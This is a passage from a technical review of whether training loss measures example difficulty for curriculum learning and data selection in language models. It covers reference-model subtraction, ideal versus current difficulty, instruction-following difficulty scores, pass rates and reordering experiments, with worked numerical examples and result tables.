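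These results come from classifiers, which predict one label per example. *No Train No Gain* (2023) retested the method on language model pretraining with a fixed compute budget. It counted the selection passes against the budget but not the training of the second model, which many runs can share. The gains disappeared when the method was compared with ordinary training whose learning rate fell to zero by the end.

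A later method, RHO-1, applies the subtraction to individual tokens. As *ssToken* (2025) describes it, developers train a reference model on high-quality data for the task, compute each token's excess loss (the current model's loss minus the reference model's), and train only on the highest-ranking tokens. Scoring each token suits language data better than scoring whole examples, since a single response can contain both a learnable calculation and an arbitrary choice of words. *ssToken* reports that methods of this type have substantially outperformed training on all tokens, but describes the reference model as a practical drawback.

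Disagreement between models gives another partial estimate of reducible loss. If two models give different predictions for the same context, at least one must be wrong, and that error is reducible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the log-probabilities of separately trained models and measure how far the loss of the combined prediction falls below the models' average loss. This drop is a lower bound on the models' average reducible loss. It misses errors the models share, and it too requires more than one model.

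### Loss under the best model and under the current one

In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Weinshall, Cohen and Amir study the problem in terms of training speed. They define an example's ideal difficulty as its loss under the best hypothesis, the parameter values that minimise the expected loss over all the data. Current loss is the example's loss under the model's present parameters. Their mathematical results concern linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and the loss is the squared error.

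They ask how much closer one training step on an example brings the parameters to their best values. If λ is the present distance from those values, η the learning rate and Ψ² the example's ideal difficulty, the expected fall in squared distance is

4 · (η λ² A − η² λ² B − η² Ψ² C)

where A, B and C are positive averages that depend only on the inputs. Ideal difficulty appears once, with a minus sign. So the model approaches the best parameters faster on examples of low ideal difficulty. (The paper's abstract states this the wrong way round; the theorem and its proof are clear.)

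Current loss has the opposite effect. Among examples of equal ideal difficulty, those with a higher current loss bring the parameters closer to the best values, if the steps are small and the data distribution meets a technical condition.

An invented case with one parameter shows both effects. The best value is 10 and the current value is 4, so the squared distance between them is 36. Each training step moves the parameter a fifth of the way towards the number in the training example.

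| Number in the example | Ideal difficulty | Current loss | Fall in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 25 | 11.00 |
| 11 | 1 | 49 | 14.84 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 2.36 |
| 15 | 25 | 121 | 21.56 |

Examples with an ideal difficulty of 1 bring an average gain of 12.92, compared with 11.96 for those with an ideal difficulty of 25. At each level of ideal difficulty, the example with the higher current loss brings the larger gain. Current loss also ranks 5 as the easiest of the four examples, although 5 is misleading and just happens to lie near the model's current mistake.

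Once the parameter reaches its best value of 10, current loss equals ideal difficulty, and every step moves the parameter away from that value. An example at 9 or 11 moves it by 0.2, and an example at 5 or 15 moves it by 1, so examples with higher current loss now do more harm. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* proves more generally that if ideal difficulty is free to vary, there are always some parameter values at which a higher current loss means slower progress.

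The proofs cover only linear regression, which has no inferior local minima where training could get stuck. They assume that labels fall above and below the best prediction equally often, and they cover only the expected effect of a single training step. They concern training speed and don't establish whether the final model is any better. Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, extend both results to a two-class linear classifier under further conditions. They also construct data that violate those conditions and for which the result about ideal difficulty fails.

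Experiments with image classifiers partly agreed with the theory. This evidence is historical, because the networks had only 1.2 million and 4,557 parameters, and the models in current fine-tuning experiments are at least a thousand times larger. The experiments used another trained network to estimate ideal difficulty. At the start of training, batches of easy images gave update directions much closer to the average over the whole dataset than batches of hard images did. After 20 epochs the difference was insignificant. The curriculum always sped up early learning, but it raised final accuracy only when the task was hard for the network.

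Ideal difficulty also differs from task complexity. Adding up twenty prices is complex, but its ideal difficulty is close to zero because a good enough model predicts the total with near certainty. Naming any season requires no reasoning, yet has an ideal difficulty of 1.386. The theory therefore supports starting with predictable, correctly labelled examples, but gives no reason to start with problems that have few steps.

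### Why hard-example mining can also work

Hard-example mining, which favours examples with high current loss, can be reconciled with curriculum learning if the curriculum sorts by ideal difficulty, meaning loss under the best model. A learner can avoid examples that even the best model would predict poorly and still spend little time on those it has already mastered.

Weinshall and Amir call an example's loss under the best hypothesis its "global" difficulty and its loss under the current hypothesis its "local" difficulty. They recommend that training favour examples with low global and high local difficulty. RHO-LOSS, which was developed from a different starting point, does roughly this by subtracting an estimate of the loss under a good model from the current loss.

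When only current loss is available, whether to favour low-loss or high-loss examples depends on the data. Weinshall and Amir expect current and ideal difficulty to be highly correlated in noisy data, where many high losses come from bad labels. A method that favours low current loss, such as self-paced learning, then steers the model towards clean examples. If current and ideal difficulty are uncorrelated, they expect hard-example mining to do better.

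The accuracies that Mindermann and colleagues report only partly fit this prediction. Selecting the examples with the highest loss beat random selection on unmodified CIFAR-10 and on CoLA, where it reached 75 percent accuracy in 8 epochs instead of 34. Its accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-10 when a tenth of the labels were random. But it did much worse than random selection on unmodified CIFAR-100, so it can fail even without added noise.

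An example may also have high loss because it is unusual. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the classes supplied 80 percent of the images. Selecting by high loss then took more images from the rare classes than random selection did. Those images were correctly labeled and learnable, but they matter little for a test set made up mostly of the common classes.

### Scores from a finished network and from the current one

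Hacohen and Weinshall tested whether it matters which network supplies the loss. They trained a modest-sized convolutional network to distinguish five kinds of small mammal in 3,000 CIFAR-100 images. In one condition, the scores came from an already trained copy of the same network, and in the other they came from the network being trained. They presented the easy images first in both conditions and repeated each condition 50 times.

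Scores from the finished network raised test accuracy throughout training, while scores from the current network lowered it throughout. The drop was largest at the beginning, when curricula had helped most in the other experiments. These results fit the distinction between ideal and current difficulty, because the finished network roughly approximates the best hypothesis, while an untrained network's losses are close to arbitrary.

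Hacohen and Weinshall conclude from a mathematical analysis that favouring either low or high current loss can help, as long as the resulting weights are positively correlated with how well the best hypothesis predicts each example. They consider the average of e^(−loss), which for the usual classification loss is the probability of the correct label. Giving some examples more weight changes this average by the covariance between the weights and those probabilities. If that covariance is largest at the best parameters, the same parameters remain best after weighting, and by a larger margin. In their experiment, favouring low current loss evidently did not meet the correlation requirement.

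This result also comes from a small image classifier, and it transfers poorly to language models in one respect. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so even the first losses reflect a great deal of learning and probably lie somewhere between those of an untrained network and those of a finished one. The best hypothesis is still unavailable, so *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) uses the average loss under trained checkpoints as a proxy for ideal difficulty.

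A finished model's scores can also be wrong. The model may have memorised wrong labels in the data it scores, which would make those examples look easy. RHO-LOSS avoids this by training the second model on other data. Hacohen and Weinshall also repeated their procedure, using each finished network to score the images for the next. They saw no further benefit, and performance fell after many repetitions. Once a network wrongly ranks an image as easy, the next network trains on it more often and becomes more likely to rank it as easy too.

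### How training at one difficulty affects the others

All these scores rate one example at a time. The value of a training order also depends on how a training step on one example affects the model's performance on the others. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* analyses this effect for groups of examples at different difficulty levels.

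Let gᵢ be the gradient of the average loss at level i, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. A training step at level j moves the parameters by −η gⱼ. For a small step, the loss at level i therefore changes by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ, where the dot product gᵢ·gⱼ is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction. A step at level i itself would change that loss by −η gᵢ·gᵢ. The paper defines the ratio of these changes as the relative transfer from j to i:

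Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ)

A value of 1 means that training at level j helps level i as much as training at level i would. A value of 0 means it has no effect on level i, and a negative value means it harms level i. The measure is not symmetric. If gᵢ is (2, 0) and gⱼ is (1, 3), a step at level j helps level i half as much as a step at level i would, but a step at level i helps level j a fifth as much as a step at level j would.

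The experiments fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters on Sudoku puzzles, synthetic arithmetic word problems (iGSM) and programming tasks (KodCode). Difficulty was measured by the number of empty cells in a puzzle, the number of reasoning steps in a word problem, and a GPT model's pass rate on a programming task. In the last stage of an easy-to-hard schedule, training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles continued to reduce the loss on easier ones. In the other two tasks, training on the hardest examples reduced the loss on easier ones much less.

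This matches the final accuracies. The "half random" schedule goes from easy to hard but replaces half the examples at each stage with random ones from all levels. The adaptive schedule sets how often each level appears based on measured transfer.

| Schedule | Sudoku | iGSM | KodCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Half random | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Fully random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
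| Adaptive | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

According to the paper, a model can safely stop training on easy Sudoku puzzles because the hard ones use the same skills. In word problems and programming, it needs to keep seeing easier examples. The adaptive schedule recalculates transfer every 25 steps from eight examples per level and brings back the levels that benefit least from training on the current one. It also beat the best fixed schedule on Sudoku and iGSM with three other models, by 2 to 6 percentage points in most cases and by about 20 on iGSM with a Llama model.

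Three tasks are limited evidence for a general theory of when curricula work, and the iGSM and KodCode test sets have only 200 problems each. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points on both, so the adaptive schedule's 1.2-point lead on KodCode could easily be due to chance. The evidence from Sudoku is stronger, with 1,000 test puzzles and a clear difference between the easy-to-hard and random schedules.

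The study did not sort examples by loss, but its formula shows that loss does not measure how training on some examples affects the rest of the data. Two groups of examples can have the same average loss, all of it reducible, while training on one helps the rest of the data and training on the other interferes with it. The effect depends on the directions of their gradients, which cannot be determined from the loss value.

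## Studies that compare loss with other measures of difficulty

If loss measures difficulty, examples with a high loss should also tend to be hard by other standards, such as expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps or the share of models that fail. Researchers usually test this with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Pearson's version uses the values, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. Correlations with loss range from weak to strong, and some of the strong ones have little to do with difficulty.

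### Difficulty labels and perturbed models

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, compared loss with difficulty labels on M23k, a set of about 23,000 medical questions with long worked answers. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions into five difficulty levels. The researchers then computed a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's loss on the first 100 tokens of each answer. The models that write such answers usually begin by restating the problem, so this loss mostly reflects how well Qwen predicts a paraphrase of the question.

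The unmodified model's loss correlated poorly with the labels. Jin and colleagues then shifted the model's parameters in a random direction, which makes its predictions worse, and measured the losses again. Losses rose more on hard problems than on easy ones. The gap grew to as much as five times its original size, and the correlation with the labels became much stronger.

The reason is a difference in curvature. If θ stands for the parameters, u for a random direction and ε for the distance moved, the loss on an example after a small move is approximately

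L(θ + εu) ≈ L(θ) + ε · g + ½ ε² · c

Here g is the slope of the loss in that direction and c is its curvature, the rate at which the slope increases. In a random direction the slope is as likely to be negative as positive, so the slope contributes little over many examples and directions. The curvature around a pretrained model is mostly positive, and Jin and colleagues found that it was greater for problems with harder labels.

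In a hypothetical example, an easy problem has a loss of 1.00 and a curvature of 2.0, and a hard one has a loss of 1.05 and a curvature of 2.4. If both slopes are zero, a move of ε = 1 raises the losses to 2.00 and 2.25, widening the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.25.

The size of the move matters, because the approximation becomes inaccurate far from the original parameters. Jin and colleagues measure the average loss at several distances, fit a smooth curve and look for the inflection point, where the curve stops bending upwards. The difficulty levels were easiest to tell apart at that distance. The method works with any random direction and needs no backward passes.

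A wider gap between the levels' average losses does not necessarily mean that loss ranks individual problems better. If the losses within each level also spread out fivefold, a hard problem would be just as likely as before to score below an easy one. The stronger correlation suggests they did not, although the paper shows the correlations only as colours on a contour plot. The difficulty labels also come from a single model, and the problems it rates as hard may not be the ones Qwen gets wrong.

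### Word statistics in pretraining text

Elgaar and Amiri found much higher correlations in pretraining data. They took 100,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They measured the loss on each sequence under many checkpoints of five models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared the average with three statistics that require no language model:

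| Statistic | Calculation | Pearson correlation with loss | Range across model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb variation | Number of different verbs ÷ square root of the number of verbs | 0.764 | 0.746 to 0.780 |
| Word frequency | Average commonness of the words, on a logarithmic scale | 0.730 | 0.717 to 0.745 |
| Age of acquisition | Average age at which people learn the words | 0.616 | 0.611 to 0.627 |

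A passage with 25 verbs, 10 of them different, has a verb variation of 10 ÷ 5 = 2.

Varied verbs and words learned late in childhood go with higher loss, as expected. The positive correlation between word frequency and loss is more surprising, because it means that text with more common words had higher loss. Most curricula that use word frequency assume the opposite.

The sources of the text largely explain this. Code from GitHub has a low average loss. It also has a low frequency score, partly because many strings in code are missing from the word list used to compute the score and count as zero. General web pages use everyday words but have a high average loss. Differences like these can produce a strong correlation across the whole collection even if the two measures are unrelated within each source.

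Elgaar and Amiri therefore warn that loss is only a proxy for ideal difficulty. It also reflects the model's size and stage of training, and the source of the text. Sorting by any of the three statistics changes which sources come first. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, puts much of the code and question-and-answer text from Stack Exchange early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late. The rankings also have odd text at their extremes, with long runs of the letter A among the text with the most common words and Spanish–English vocabulary lists among the text with the most varied verbs.

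These correlations are much higher than those of Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, who found that text features were almost unrelated to learning difficulty in SNLI. The difference may be due to confounding by source. SNLI contains only one kind of text, but many instruction datasets mix code, conversation and mathematics, so sorting their examples by loss could partly sort them by source.

Elgaar and Amiri also trained models from scratch on the sorted text, for up to 300 billion tokens. In models of up to 70 million parameters, random order often gave noisier gradients than the sorted orders, but the differences were small and inconsistent in larger models. On grammar tests, sorting by verb variation raised accuracy on one kind of wh-question by about 9 percentage points when averaged over five model sizes, but it gave no benefit at the largest size. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy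 on superlative quantifiers (phrases such as "at least") by about 14 points.

In a 31-million-parameter model, reversing the verb-variation order removed the accuracy advantage it had late in training, so the direction of the order mattered. But every order also changed when the model saw each source, and the experiments can't separate the effect of that timing from the effect of difficulty. Sorting examples within each source would better isolate the effect of difficulty.

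### Human ratings and model results

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared six human measures of difficulty with one based on loss. They used GSM8K and three other question datasets, which cover school science, general knowledge, and science and mathematics at high-school and college level. The human measures were grade level, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps, although no dataset had all six.

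The researchers computed the loss-based measure with four models of about seven to eight billion parameters each. For the fullest version, they trained each model on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples and averaged the probability it gave to the correct label of a test question across the five training sizes. A question is hard by this measure if the models still give the correct label a low probability after training on similar questions. A simpler version used the models without this training.

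The Spearman correlations between the measures were "fairly low", which means they ranked the questions differently. Yet a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, became less accurate as the questions became harder by every measure, including the loss-based one, except answer length in the high-school and college questions. Each measure thus contains some information about what models get wrong.

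This supports using loss as a difficulty signal, because the losses of small models help predict the failures of a larger one. The evidence applies most directly to short labels, where wording has little effect on the loss. Hase and colleagues left the loss-based measure out of the correlation analysis for GSM8K because the small models had extremely high losses. They consider the measure valid only when the models predict the data reasonably well. Ranking problems by loss may therefore tell a developer very little when the problems are far beyond the model's ability.

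Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made a larger comparison using models' right and wrong answers in place of loss. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks from a public leaderboard and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

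P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50 percent chance at difficulty 1 and a 12 percent chance at difficulty 3. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. The resulting difficulty scores also worked for the newer Qwen3 models, whose answers were not used in the fit. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

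Most human measures had little or no positive correlation with these scores, and the same measure could behave differently on different benchmarks:

| Human measure | Benchmark | Spearman correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | −0.13 |
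| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | −0.28 |

The contrast in reasoning steps matters especially for curricula that sort by complexity. GSM8K problems mostly combine the same few arithmetic operations, so they may differ mainly in the number of steps. MATH problems also differ in the kind of step they require, and a short solution can depend on an unusual idea.

On competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found that language models tended to be less accurate on problems that people rated as harder, with a Spearman correlation of −0.52 between average model accuracy and human difficulty ratings. Difficulty scores fitted to the answers of 35 models agreed with the human ratings about equally well. This agreement is about as strong as the best results from Kordi and colleagues, but many problems are still hard for people but not for models, or the reverse.

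Human labels mainly describe what people find hard, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, so a low correlation with human ratings is weak evidence against loss. Models' actual failures are a better standard for how hard an example is for a model. But scores pooled from thousands of models describe difficulty for models in general, and the model a developer wants to train may have unusual strengths and gaps.

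### Familiar wording

Comparing different responses to the same question can show what affects loss besides the complexity of the task. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, took questions from five datasets that came with human-written solutions and had several language models answer them. They then measured the perplexity of all the responses under Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The model-written responses had much lower perplexity than the human-written ones. Because the tasks were identical, their intrinsic complexity cannot explain the difference.

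One question is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution and GPT-4's solution both reach 17. The human solution puts the numbers into the distance formula in one line, then gives a shortcut using a right triangle. GPT-4 first explains the Pythagorean theorem, then works through the calculation line by line.

Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on each kind of response, using at most 1,000 examples per dataset. The table shows accuracy on test questions from the same dataset. ECQA tests common sense, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

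| Dataset | Mistral, human responses | Mistral, GPT-4 responses | Llama 2, human responses | Llama 2, GPT-4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 59.7% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| ECQA | 68.0% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| HumanEval | 32.3% | 36.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| MBPP | 27.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

The GPT-4 responses gave better results in all ten comparisons, although some differences were tiny. Before fine-tuning, Mistral solved 41.3 percent of the GSM8K problems, so training on the human solutions added only about two points.

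The GPT-4 responses were also more detailed, averaging about 327 tokens in algebra compared with 162 for the human ones. To test whether detail explained their benefit, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step. These versions averaged 484 tokens, but Mistral reached only 22.3 percent accuracy after training on them, so more detail was evidently not enough. The researchers attribute the rest of the benefit to familiarity, meaning that the response resembles text the model being trained would likely produce.

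Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, likewise found that fine-tuning on model-written data improved performance on the target task more than fine-tuning on the original responses, and harmed performance on other tasks less. Low loss can therefore indicate useful training data even when the problems are no easier.

Loss also depends heavily on which model wrote the responses. Jin and colleagues had six language models answer mathematics questions and measured the loss of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the first 100 tokens of each response. The average ranged from 1.00 for one of Google's Gemma models to 1.83 for Microsoft's Phi-4, while the standard deviation within each model's responses was only 0.30 to 0.48. If a dataset combined the Gemma and Phi-4 responses, sorting it by this loss would mostly separate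 them by model.

These losses did not predict which author's responses would be best for fine-tuning. Phi-4's responses had the highest loss, but after fine-tuning on 1,000 of them, the Qwen model averaged 37 percent on four mathematics tests, the second-best result of the six. Fine-tuning on responses from the Gemma model with the lowest loss gave an average of 25 percent. Across all six, the Spearman correlation between loss and final accuracy is about −0.09.

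The result changed when Jin and colleagues asked each teacher model to explain the problem in its own words before solving it. Lower loss on these explanations was associated with a more accurate student. They argue that a familiar description of the problem lets the student focus on learning the solution, while unfamiliar steps in the solution may be what it needs to learn. This interpretation is plausible, but six teachers are too few to establish it.

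Having the same author write every response removes only some of this variation. Ren, Chen and Liu note in *Efficiently Selecting Response Generation Strategies for Synthetic Data Construction by Self-Aligned Perplexity* that responses to a question can also vary with the prompting strategy, and that how they are generated can significantly affect the fine-tuned model.

### Formatting and memorised text

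Formatting can lower the average loss without making the task easier. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and the developer wraps it in a fixed template of 40 tokens, which the model has learned to predict with an average loss of 0.02. The average for the whole response falls to (20 + 0.8) ÷ 50 = 0.416, about a fifth of what it was, while the summed loss rises only from 20 to 20.8. Fixed syntax may be one reason for the low loss of GitHub code in The Pile, but code also differs from the other text in content, so that comparison does not measure the effect of formatting alone.

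Memorised text has a similar effect. If a model has seen a ten-step solution many times, it may give every token a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of about 0.01. It might still fail if the numbers in the problem were changed. The low loss would show that the model predicts the original solution well, but not that it can solve similar problems.

It is hard to establish how much memorisation changes a ranking because developers rarely know everything in a model's pretraining data. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had already seen the test questions, and they suspected that one model, Qwen 72B, had trained on the general-knowledge questions together with worked reasoning. This is a reason to be cautious about low losses on public datasets, but it does not show how large the effect on a ranking is.

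### The instruction-following difficulty score

The loss on a response depends partly on how predictable its text would be after any prompt at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, try to remove this part by computing the average loss twice, once with the prompt and once without it. They call the ratio the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

IFD = average loss with the prompt ÷ average loss without the prompt

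As with IterIT's ratio, a low score means that the prompt makes the response much more likely. A score near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps, which the researchers take as a sign that the instruction is hard for the model to follow. A score above 1 means that the prompt makes the response less likely. The researchers discard these examples because the prompt and response probably do not belong together. Before scoring, they train the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it has some ability to follow instructions.

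*Superfiltering* (2024) divides perplexities instead of losses, as IterIT does, so its version depends on the difference between the two losses rather than their ratio. Both versions have the same cut-off at 1, but they can rank examples below it differently.

To see when each version corrects for wording, suppose three people write correct solutions to the same geometry problem, one in wording familiar to the model and two in unfamiliar wording.

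| Solution | Loss with prompt | Loss without prompt | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar wording, both losses multiplied by 2.67 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar wording, both losses raised by 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Both unfamiliar solutions are more than twice as hard as the familiar one when difficulty is measured by ordinary loss. The ratio of losses fully corrects for the effect of wording if the wording multiplies both losses by the same factor, and the ratio of perplexities does so if the wording adds the same amount to both losses. There is no reason to expect real differences in wording to follow either pattern exactly.

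Even with a perfect correction for wording, an easy task could still get a high score. The request "Write a story about anything you like" barely helps a model predict one particular story, so the score will be close to 1, even though any competent model could carry out the request. The ratio also doesn't measure how many reasoning steps a task needs or whether the reference response is correct.

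Long responses cause a further problem because each token's loss also depends on the earlier part of the response. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, give the example of a response that begins by mentioning a famous scientist called Albert. The model can then predict "Einstein" with or without the instruction. They measured how much the prompt changed the log-probability of each response token in a version of the Alpaca dataset with answers by GPT-4. The change was 0.01 or less for about 22 percent of tokens under GPT-2, and for about 28 percent under newer Llama and Qwen models.

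Averaging over such tokens can make an uninformative example look valuable. If the prompt raised every token's log-probability by just 0.01, the ratio of perplexities would be e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99, almost the highest score the cut-off allows. Fu and colleagues therefore count only the tokens that the prompt affects most. They also found that small changes in wording can still change the score a lot. In an example that asks for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply.

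This sensitivity makes the cut-off awkward, because a change in score from 0.99 to 1.01 moves an example from among the first selected to discarded. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware-design language Verilog, still discards every example that scores 1 or above. It justifies the cut-off on the grounds that it follows from the definition of the score and needs no tuning.

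Researchers also disagree about what the score measures. Fu and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of quality, while *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) treats it as a sign of difficulty. The latter paper reports that rewriting a set of instructions raised the average score from 0.6423 to 0.6823, and concludes that the rewriting did not succeed merely by making the tasks easier. But a higher score could also mean that the new instructions gave the model less information about the response.

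The score has had some success in choosing training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about the highest-scoring 5 percent of Alpaca and compared it with one trained on the full dataset. Human judges preferred the first model's answers on 49 of 100 instructions and the full-data model's on 26, with no preference on 25. The first model also had a higher average on four benchmarks, 52.1 against 50.2, although its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was lower, at 36.5 against 41.7. Training on the lowest-scoring examples gave the worst results of all the selection methods they tried. On another dataset, WizardLM, a model trained on the top 10 percent did slightly worse on the benchmarks than one trained on the full data, averaging 51.6 against 52.8.

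### Pass rate

Pass rate avoids the wording problem because it depends only on whether the model's final answers are correct. Two solutions that end in 17 count equally, however they are written. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the difficulty of a question as the share of sampled answers that are wrong, or 1 minus the pass rate.

This score takes far more compute than loss. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 problems with answers of 500 tokens each. Computing loss on the reference responses means processing 5 million tokens. Sampling 20 answers to each problem means generating 100 million tokens, and the tokens within each answer have to be generated one after another.

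Fewer samples make the score cheaper but less precise. With eight independent answers, a question that the model solves half the time has an estimated pass rate with a standard error of 18 percentage points. With 20 answers the standard error is still 11 points. Very hard questions are another problem. If p is the chance that one answer is correct, the chance of at least one correct answer among G independent attempts is

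1 − (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a question with probability p = 0.02, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is only 15 percent. The measured pass rate will therefore usually be zero, as it would be for a question the model can never solve. Zhou and colleagues point out that this calculation is optimistic, because a model's attempts at the same question tend to fail in similar ways. Loss can still differ among questions with a measured pass rate of zero, but the differences may not reflect difficulty.

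Pass rate also requires answers that a program can check. That is practical for a whole number or for code that comes with tests, but not for an essay or most advice. Even some mathematical answers are hard to check, and Ren and colleagues removed MATH problems whose answers were inequalities or complicated expressions because their program could only compare numbers reliably. A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning or luck, and random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right.

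The model's confidence in its own answers is a substitute that is easier to obtain, but it can stop being informative. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct sampled answers. As training went on, the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answers approached 100 percent, whether the answers were right or wrong. Confidence then no longer distinguished the problems the model solved from those it failed, although checking the answers still did.

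For supervised fine-tuning, however, pass rate doesn't measure how familiar the reference solution's style is to the model. A model may solve a problem on every attempt and still have a high loss on a reference solution in an unfamiliar style. Training on that solution can change how the model writes, or even make its answers worse.

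## Experiments that reorder the same data by loss

The most direct way to test a loss-based curriculum is to train copies of one model on the same examples, with the same number of passes and training settings, so that the runs differ only in order and random variation. One copy trains on the examples in forward order (from low to high score), another in shuffled order, and sometimes a third in reverse order. Three recent studies ran this test with perplexity as the score. Forward order helped slightly in one, had no clear benefit in another, and greatly reduced accuracy in the third, where reverse order worked far better.

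A shuffled baseline is one of many possible orders, so its result depends partly on chance. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each, and measured the loss on held-out text. Comparing one run of each mixture would have contradicted the 25-run averages between 16.5 and 43.7 percent of the time, depending on the learning rate. Part of the cause is that AdamW, the usual training algorithm, keeps a running average of recent gradients, so an example's influence depends on its position.

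Sweeney also estimates how many runs a fair comparison needs. If Δ is the true gap between two training methods and σ is the standard deviation between shuffles, each method needs about 15.7 · (σ/Δ)² runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. A gap half as large as σ requires about 63 runs of each method. The three perplexity studies report a single result per order.

### Pretrained models and mathematics problems

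Jia and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had any instruction tuning, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Each run made three passes over 20,000 problems from MetaMathQA, an automatically generated set of mathematics questions with answers. The researchers tested each model on 512 problems from each of five sources: MetaMathQA, GSM8K, MATH, ASDiv and MathBench.

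This experiment orders problems by the model's confidence, not by per-example loss, because it computes sequence perplexity on the model's own sampled answers. The two seem to have differed here. In the training curves for a related score, token-level perplexity, runs that started on low-perplexity problems had a higher training loss at first. Training loss is measured on the reference responses, so the problems on which the model was most confident may have had some of the higher losses.

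The table gives the average accuracy over the five tests, both with strict sorting and with three shuffled tiers.

| Model | Shuffled | Forward | Reverse | Forward, tiers | Reverse, tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 47.0% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.7% | 47.8% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.5% | 52.5% | 48.4% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

Strict forward order beat reverse order in 11 of 15 comparisons and the shuffled baseline in 10 of 15, counting each model on each test separately. By chance alone, 15 independent comparisons would produce at least 10 wins about 15 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the five tests all measure the same trained model and are not independent.

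The 15 individual gaps between forward order and the shuffled baseline are also small. The largest is 5.7 percentage points, for Gemma on MetaMathQA. With 512 problems, the difference between two scores near 50 or 60 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than 6 points could easily be chance. Averaging over the five tests reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points. On these averages, forward order clearly beat reverse order for Gemma and Llama, but its lead of about 2 points over the shuffled baseline is still inconclusive.

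Mistral did better in reverse order, both with strict sorting and with tiers. The gap in the tiered run was 11 points on GSM8K, which test sampling alone is unlikely to explain. But results also vary between training runs, and two of the study's other scores suggest by how much. Token-level perplexity and token-level entropy both measure how the model spreads its probability over its five most likely next tokens. If both average this over the whole answer, one is an exponential of the other and they should rank problems almost identically. Yet when Llama trained from high to low, it scored 66.0 percent on GSM8K with the perplexity ranking and 56.8 percent with the entropy ranking. If the two orders were nearly identical, variation between runs could account for this 9-point difference, which is larger than most of the effects in the study.

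Jia and colleagues also ordered the problems by measures of the task itself. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model count the reasoning steps in each problem, rate its notation from basic arithmetic to advanced symbols, and rate how hard it was to understand. The table shows how often strict easy-to-hard sorting beat strict hard-to-easy sorting on each measure.

| Score | Wins for easy problems first |
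|---|---|
| Symbol complexity | 11 of 15 |
| Sequence perplexity | 11 of 15 |
| Pass rate | 10 of 15 |
| Reasoning steps | 6 of 15 |
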